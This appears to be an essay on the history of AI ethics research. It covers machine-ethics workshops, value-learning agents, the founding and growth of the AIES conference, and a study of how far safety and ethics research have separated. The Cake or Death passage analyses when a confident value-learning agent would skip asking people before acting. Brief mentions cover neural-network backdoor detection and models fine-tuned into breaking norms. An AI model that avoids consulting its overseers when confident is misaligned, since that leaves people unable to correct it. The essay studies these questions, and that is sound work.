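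The Andersons and Vincent Berenz presented a robot version in San Francisco. *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson) lists the robot's seven duties, including honoring commitments, staying ready for use and not standing still for too long. The robot ranks its actions by the learned rule and performs the highest-ranked one. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the robot in both simulated and physical form.

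### Values as something to find out

In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) proposed an agent that keeps learning what people value while it makes decisions, unlike GenEth, which finishes learning before the robot has to act. They treated the correct utility function as a fact about the world that the agent cannot observe directly. The agent starts with several candidate functions and a probability for each, updates the probabilities as evidence comes in, and follows the plan with the highest expected utility. This framework, a partially observable Markov decision process, can also model a robot that is unsure where it is.

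One of their two test problems was "Cake or Death", which they took from Stuart Armstrong. An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake someone a cake or to kill three people, and considers the two equally likely. Baking is worth 1 if baking is right, killing is worth 3 if killing is right, and the wrong choice is worth 0. The agent can also ask which is right before acting, without penalty.

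Bake at once: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Kill at once: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

Ask, then do what is right: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

The agent therefore asks. Armstrong had worried that an agent that learns its values might avoid asking, because the answer could change its goal and lead it to act against its current one. In the version by Abel and colleagues, the agent's goal is always to maximize the true utility. An answer changes only the agent's beliefs about what that utility is, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant.

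The result is less reassuring if asking reduces the agent's reward. If it does so by more than 0.5, the agent does better to kill at once. If the agent is already 90 percent sure that killing is right, a reduction of more than 0.1 is enough. As in the off-switch game, a confident agent has less reason to consult anyone. A designer could add a large penalty for wrongful killing, but would then be specifying the most important value by hand.

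In the other problem, a robot must fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, without knowing whether the owner cares more about the object or the robot. It asks the owner only when there is a fire. Abel and colleagues argued that such an agent would not carry out horrible medical experiments to learn whether they are wrong, because the expected loss would be too great. This holds only if the agent already gives enough weight to the possibility that they are wrong. Large problems also can't be solved exactly, so a real agent would have to approximate. Abel and colleagues left open who should teach the agent when people disagree.

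### Rewards from stories

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison looked for values in stories, which show how people in a society normally behave. *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Georgia Tech's account of their Phoenix paper, gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a prescription as fast as possible. The fastest way is to rob the pharmacy, but in most stories about such an errand, people wait in line and pay.

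An earlier program by Riedl's group collects many short accounts of the same errand from people online. It combines them into a plot graph, a record of which events must come before others and which never occur together. A second program, Quixote, expands the graph into a tree of all the stories it allows. Quixote then trains an agent by trial and error, rewarding it for each event that continues one of those stories.

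Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tested the second half of this in a simulated town with a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy. Their graph allowed 213 stories. For each new story event, the agent earned 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that contained the event, and it lost 1 point for every other step. After 200,000 practice rounds, the agent got a prescription, withdrew money, bought the strong drug and went home. When a request for a prescription failed, which happened 25 percent of the time, the agent tried the other doctor. If that failed too, it bought a weaker drug that needed no prescription. It never stole, although stealing would have taken fewer steps.

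This success is narrow because Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph by hand, so the experiment did not test whether a program can extract values from real stories. They also chose the size of the rewards by hand and found no general method for setting it. *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* quotes Riedl as saying that Quixote had not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal", so the agent would steal again if the bonus for speed were large enough.

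Later work used stories that other people had written. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) used accounts by paid online workers to train agents in a simulated bank robbery. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one, to train models to recognize which behavior fits social norms. They then tested the models on two unrelated tasks.

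In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that training older versions of Anthropic's large language model Claude on stories of AIs behaving well reduced misbehavior, which supports Riedl and Harrison's basic idea. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped. The most striking result came from training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut its own misbehavior to about zero on one test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases similar to the test raised the test score without improving the results of separate audits, so a good score on such a test is weak evidence of good values.

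### A separate layer or a single score

The dispute in Austin was about whether to keep a machine's ethics separate from the rest of its decision-making. Dennis's filter keeps them separate. Abel's agent and Quixote combine ethics and practical aims in one number. The Andersons' robot uses a single ranking for everything, including when to recharge, but the ranking comes from a rule that people can read.

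The two sides can agree about what a robot should do. Winfield's first robots used a single score, a weighted sum of progress toward the target and danger to the robot and the people. Dennis and colleagues pointed out that suitable weights make such a sum behave like their filter. For example, if severities are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a designer can multiply the severity for the person by 100 and add the severity for the robot. The severity for the robot then matters only when two actions are equally good for the person. The separate layer still has the advantage that an engineer can check it on its own.

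Strict priorities can rule out reasonable exceptions, though. To avoid being destroyed, a robot might need to move slightly too close to someone, and Dennis and colleagues conceded that their language could not express this exception. Their filter also judges one action at a time, so it can let the robot move into a position where every remaining option is bad, as happened when the robot moved to the far corner. An agent like Abel's, which plans several steps ahead, could have considered the chance that someone would walk toward the hole.

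*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* describes a compromise in which the agent plans a whole course of action for its task, subject to an ethical framework that the designer states separately. This seems better than either side's answer in Austin because the agent looks ahead and engineers can inspect the ethical framework separately, but it still relies on good predictions.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) also uses a separate layer. It takes agents trained to maximize reward in text-based games and uses ethical classifiers to steer their choices during play, without retraining them. The designer can adjust particular kinds of behavior, such as power-seeking. But a classifier can misjudge a situation, so this layer lacks the guarantee that Dennis and colleagues proved for theirs.

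### What behavior leaves out

By 2017, Stuart Russell and others had suggested aligning machines with human values through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's utility function from their behavior. At the 2017 workshop in San Francisco, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz objected in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that a machine cannot learn ethics from behavior alone.

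One example from Arnold and colleagues is a shopper who wants a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to the shopper. Buying it yields 60 − 30 = 30. Stealing it yields 60, minus a penalty of 100 if the shopper is caught. If the chance of being caught is q, stealing yields 60 − 100q on average, which is more than 30 whenever q is below 30 percent. A self-interested shopper will therefore steal from a badly guarded shop. Arnold and colleagues argued that a machine that learns from such shoppers will learn to steal too.

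Better role models would not solve the whole problem. People judge an action partly by the intention and reasons behind it, the norms that apply, and what the person would have done in other circumstances. One person may call a nurse for someone in pain while another holds the patient's hand, and both are following the norm of caring for someone who is suffering. A machine might also learn to stand in line without being able to explain why people do it. If something then goes wrong, nobody can look up the principle it acted on and correct it. Arnold and colleagues wanted hybrid systems that represent legal and moral principles explicitly and use them to make decisions.

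Defenders of inverse reinforcement learning can correctly reply that a robot can learn what a thief wants without wanting it too. But a robot that serves the thief would still help with the theft unless it also gave weight to the shopkeeper's interests, and watching people does not settle whose interests to count. A stronger reply is that machines can learn from more than behavior. Abel and colleagues had already allowed for learning from human feedback and ordinary language, and people can tell a machine their reasons. This answers much of the objection about intentions and norms. The objection about accountability still holds, because a utility function inferred from many kinds of evidence may be just as hard to inspect. The faulty driving rule shows the advantage of explicit principles, since a reader can see what is wrong with it.

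In the talk before Arnold's, *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) looked for a general theory of moral decision making. They started from the success of decision theory and game theory, the mathematics of choosing when the result depends on other people's choices. A better algorithm in these fields helps with many applications at once. Moral decisions have no comparable theory, so designers might have to write a new set of rules for every system.

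Conitzer and colleagues proposed two ways to avoid this. One is to build moral reasoning into game theory. The other is to collect people's judgments of many situations, describe each situation by its features, and train a program to predict the judgments people would make of new ones. The two approaches could complement each other. A standard game-theoretic model counts only how much each player values the final outcomes, so it may treat a gain from a broken promise like any other gain. The trained program could identify the moves that people regard as betrayal, and researchers could use game theory to work out how others would respond to them. This was a research proposal. The program would also learn any prejudice in the judgments, the same problem as with Arnold's machine, which learns the habits of thieves.

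### Bryson's case against machines that people owe something

Joanna Bryson asked instead whether people should build machines that they would have to treat well for the machines' own sake. Philosophers call a being that is owed such concern a moral patient. Bryson, who had spoken on the subject in Phoenix, argued against building such machines in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2016), a paper for an AAAI symposium at Stanford that spring.

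Bryson argued that people must choose whether AI deserves moral concern, rather than discover it, because they decide both how to build AI and which ethical rules to live by. Bryson took ethics to be the set of behaviors that keeps a society going, and concluded that a society would gain nothing by making its machines objects of moral concern or giving them moral responsibility. Duties toward machines could compete with duties toward people, and a manufacturer could blame a machine for what the manufacturer had done. Because nobody is obliged to build such machines, Bryson concluded that building them would be wrong.

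A machine does not have to be a moral patient to behave well. Arnold and colleagues cite Bryson to support judging AI systems by what they do, without assuming that acting ethically requires feelings or a capacity for pain. The Andersons' care robot has a duty to maintain itself, but this can be entirely for the patients' benefit, because the robot needs a charged battery to help them.

Bryson's conclusion is easiest to act on if builders know in advance which designs would create moral patients. If they are unsure, they might build one by accident, and the duty not to build it would not settle how they should treat it.

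## From workshop to conference: the founding of AIES

Seven months after the San Francisco workshop, the special interest group on artificial intelligence (SIGAI) of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) announced a full conference on similar themes. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) would meet in New Orleans in February 2018, just before AAAI's main conference.

ACM SIGAI's announcement, *New Conference* (2017), argued that AI raised concerns about value alignment, biased data, regulation and lost jobs, and that only people from many disciplines could find the best ways to address them. It listed 12 topics. Some, such as value alignment and "Controlling AI", were familiar from the workshops, while fairness and law had hardly come up there.

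A conference paper counts as a finished publication in computer science, but journals in some other fields refuse work that has already appeared in conference proceedings. The AIES organizers therefore let authors publish a one-page abstract with a link to the full paper, so that they could still submit the paper to a journal.

The four program chairs each covered one area. Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova took AI, the Harvard economist Jason Furman took jobs, and Huw Price of Cambridge took philosophy. SIGAI had not yet found a chair for law when it announced the conference, and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University later filled the post. The steering committee, according to AIES's *Steering Committee*, consisted of Rossi, Vincent Conitzer, Bobby Schnabel, Subbarao Kambhampati for AAAI and Sven Koenig for SIGAI.

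SIGAI took a 50 percent financial stake in AIES, according to the *ACM SIGAI Activity Report* for its members (Koenig, Das and colleagues, 2018). The conference's *Program Guide* (2018) lists six sponsors: IBM, DeepMind's ethics group, the accounting firm PwC, Tulane University, FLI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks.

### New Orleans, 2018

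The first AIES opened at Tulane on the evening of February 1 and continued at a hotel for the next two days. Koenig and colleagues give the date as "February 13", apparently because a dash dropped out of "February 1–3".

The conference received 162 submissions and accepted 61. Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei reported in their retrospective, part of AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2018), that registration sold out at over 300 people. Rossi later said more than 250. Both figures are several times what a typical AAAI workshop drew.

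The opening panel at Tulane, free to the public, was about "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence" and included Paula Boddington, one of the San Francisco organizers. The next morning Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad presented the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide which of two groups of people a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill. Three million players had made 40 million such decisions. This was the dilemma from Austin on a much larger scale. Rahwan and Awad wanted to describe people's attitudes, but Kuipers and Mattei noted that readers kept taking the results as advice on what cars should do. Critics also doubted that answers about such unrealistic cases meant much.

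The papers filled eight sessions of four talks each. Each speaker had ten minutes, including questions, and then all four discussed their papers with the audience for 20 minutes. Furman, the economist, chaired the session on value alignment, where Ryan Carey presented the paper on robots with faulty code. Judging by the titles, his was the only talk of the 32 about whether a machine would let people shut it down. One session covered bias and fairness, and two covered law. The topic of jobs had a program chair and an invited talk but no session of papers, so economics got less time at the conference than the list of chairs suggests.

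In that invited talk, the economist Richard Freeman pointed out that earlier predictions of mass unemployment from automation had not come true, and that inequality was rising before AI had much economic effect. The philosopher Patrick Lin argued that giving a machine good values would not be enough. Even on an ordinary drive, a self-driving car has to choose its position in the lane, and good values can conflict over that choice with no agreed way to resolve the conflict.

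The meeting reminded Kuipers of a large AI conference in 1973, the first in its series that he had attended. Both were inspiring, and the papers at both were "all over the place", often with little connection to each other.

### Did the workshops lead to AIES?

The 2018 schedule suggests that AIES took the place of a fourth workshop on AI, ethics and society. AAAI listed 16 workshops for its conference that year and canceled one, and none of the remaining 15 was on ethics and society. AIES had nearly the same name as the earlier workshops and met on the same two days as the 2018 workshops.

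The workshops and AIES also had many people in common. The Future of Life Institute's schedule for Phoenix lists Rossi and Conitzer in the afternoon set aside for its grant recipients. Both also contributed to the San Francisco program, Rossi as a co-author of a talk on representing ethical theories compactly. Koenig co-edited the Phoenix papers and chaired SIGAI when it helped to found AIES. Four of the six San Francisco organizers (Boddington, Judy Goldsmith, Kuipers and Toby Walsh) joined the first AIES program committee. At least ten of that committee's 44 members had organized a workshop, edited its papers or contributed to its program.

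However, the committee's membership is weak evidence, because AI ethics was still a small field in 2018 and any conference on it would have recruited many of the same people. The founders' participation is stronger evidence, since three of the five steering committee members had taken part in the workshops before AIES existed.

Rossi gave a founder's account of AIES in an interview with ACM (2019). Rossi argued that AI ethics needs sociologists, psychologists, philosophers and economists as well as AI researchers, and that "there was no scientific conference" where they could all present their work to each other. AAAI and ACM "immediately supported" the idea of starting one, Rossi said. Neither Rossi nor SIGAI, in its announcement, mentioned the workshops. Rossi's claim is compatible with their existence, since they were one-day events rather than conferences and most of their speakers were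 computer scientists. But the account suggests that Rossi saw AIES as filling a gap the workshops had left.

SIGAI also had its own reasons for helping to found AIES. Koenig, Das and colleagues (2017) report in *ACM SIGAI Activity Report* that, in the year before the announcement, the group appointed two ethics officers, ran a student essay contest on the responsible use of AI, held a webinar on AI ethics and joined an ethics initiative of the engineering society IEEE. A year later, it presented the founding of AIES as a way of keeping its promise to further the discussion of responsible AI. But this work was connected to the workshops through the two ethics officers, Kuipers and Mattei, who had both contributed to them.

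It is therefore a reasonable inference that AIES succeeded the workshops. The workshops had shown that an audience existed and had brought several of the founders together. The plan to give law, economics and philosophy equal standing with computer science seems to have come from Rossi and the two societies. FLI may also have mattered, since it had funded projects by Rossi and Conitzer, organized half of the Phoenix program and sponsored the first AIES.

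### SafeAI and the later conferences

In January 2019, AIES took place in Honolulu, again alongside AAAI. Google, Facebook, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation became sponsors, according to AIES's *Program Guide* (2019), and both nonprofits concerned with catastrophic risk continued their sponsorship.

AAAI's own workshop program in 2019 included SafeAI, a workshop on AI safety. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge co-organized the workshop, and its account, *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), reports 22 papers. An IBM team won the best paper prize for a way to detect backdoors, which are hidden faults that an attacker plants in a neural network. The invited talks dealt with inputs designed to fool a network and with proving what a system can and cannot do. These topics were closer to conventional safety engineering than to "Corrigibility", though SafeAI also welcomed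 work on ethical design and regulation.

Safety and ethics now had separate meetings. SafeAI took place on January 27, the first day of the main AIES program, so people interested in both had to choose between them that day. Some people still attended both, and Rossi gave a keynote at SafeAI while serving on the AIES steering committee.

AIES took place alongside AAAI for one more year and then moved to its own dates. The figures in this table come from AIES's *Program Guide* (2025), and the locations up to 2024 come from dblp's *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES)*.

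| Year | Place | Papers submitted | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | New Orleans | 162 | 61 |
| 2019 | Honolulu | 220 | 70 |
| 2020 | New York | 211 | 71 |
| 2021 | online | 278 | 106 |
| 2022 | Oxford | 235 | 79 |
| 2023 | Montréal | 237 | 68 |
| 2024 | San Jose | 468 | 150 |
| 2025 | Madrid | 748 | 238 |

Submissions hardly grew between 2019 and 2023, then tripled in two years. The co-chairs of the Madrid conference accepted 32 percent of submissions, compared with 29 percent in 2023, though they called their selection the most competitive to date.

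Every volume of the conference proceedings from 2018 to 2023 had at least one editor who had taken part in the workshops: Rossi (twice), Conitzer (twice), Walsh and Kuipers. Mattei and Emanuelle Burton, who co-wrote the Austin paper on teaching, were two of the three program chairs for the Madrid conference, which included a panel on how to teach AI ethics and to whom.

The subjects changed more than the people did. Sessions in Madrid covered bias, the workplace, the making of datasets and the power of AI companies. AIhub's *Reflections from #AIES2025* (2026) describes a session on language models in medicine and human rights. Alignment was still on the program. The San Francisco panel had asked what value alignment is and how to achieve it, while a Madrid discussion called "Alignment with Whom?" was about whose judgment an aligned system should follow, which Abel and colleagues had left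 open in 2016.

AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), the call for papers for the conference scheduled for October 2026 in Malmö, Sweden, described AI as infrastructure that shapes government, work and social relations. The conference still accepted some technical work on alignment. In one paper, summarized in TUM's *The ii group has two papers accepted at the 9th AAAI/ACM Conference*, Long Hoang Nguyen and three co-authors trained AI models further on examples of people breaking norms. The models then departed from norms themselves when given difficult dilemmas.

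AAAI's main conference had meanwhile taken up alignment. The January 2026 meeting in Singapore, whose proceedings Koenig co-edited, had a special track on the subject (dblp, *40th AAAI 2026*). Researchers no longer needed a workshop to present technical work on alignment at AAAI.

### How far safety and ethics research have separated

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how separate the two fields are. They collected papers from 2020 to 2025 from 12 conferences, including AIES and AAAI, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They used "safety" to mean work on keeping AI systems reliable and under control, and "ethics" to mean mainly work on fairness, accountability and present harms. About 45 percent of the papers contained only safety keywords, 46 percent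 contained only ethics keywords, and 9.5 percent contained both.

Roytburg and Miller then looked at who writes with whom, counting only authors with at least two of these papers, and found that both authors belonged to the same side in 83.1 percent of collaborations. They concluded that the two communities are insular and that only a few people connect them.

The method inflates the first of these findings. Roytburg and Miller assigned each author to a side by the keywords in that author's papers, and a paper's keywords count for all its co-authors. Co-authors therefore tend to land on the same side even if nobody chooses collaborators by field. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but this does not remove the effect.

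The evidence that a few people connect the two fields is weaker still. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two sides, but when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have very many co-authors, whatever their subject. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised the share of same-side collaborations only from 83.1 to 85.8 percent.

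The small share of papers with both kinds of keyword is better evidence of a split, at least in subject matter. Roytburg and Miller trace the split to two complaints. Some ethics researchers object that work on unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that a demand for justice is hard to turn into a requirement a system can meet. Roytburg and Miller suggest shared tests, such as one that a model passes only if it resists attempts to get around its safety rules and treats different groups fairly. They also want joint conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together.

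This split differs from the disputes at the workshops. The ethics researchers there mostly worked on machine ethics and, like the safety researchers, asked how a machine should choose its actions. Fairness research, which makes up much of the ethics side in Roytburg and Miller's data, was almost absent from the workshops and got its own session at the first AIES. The data begin in 2020, so they cannot show whether the two fields were closer before then.
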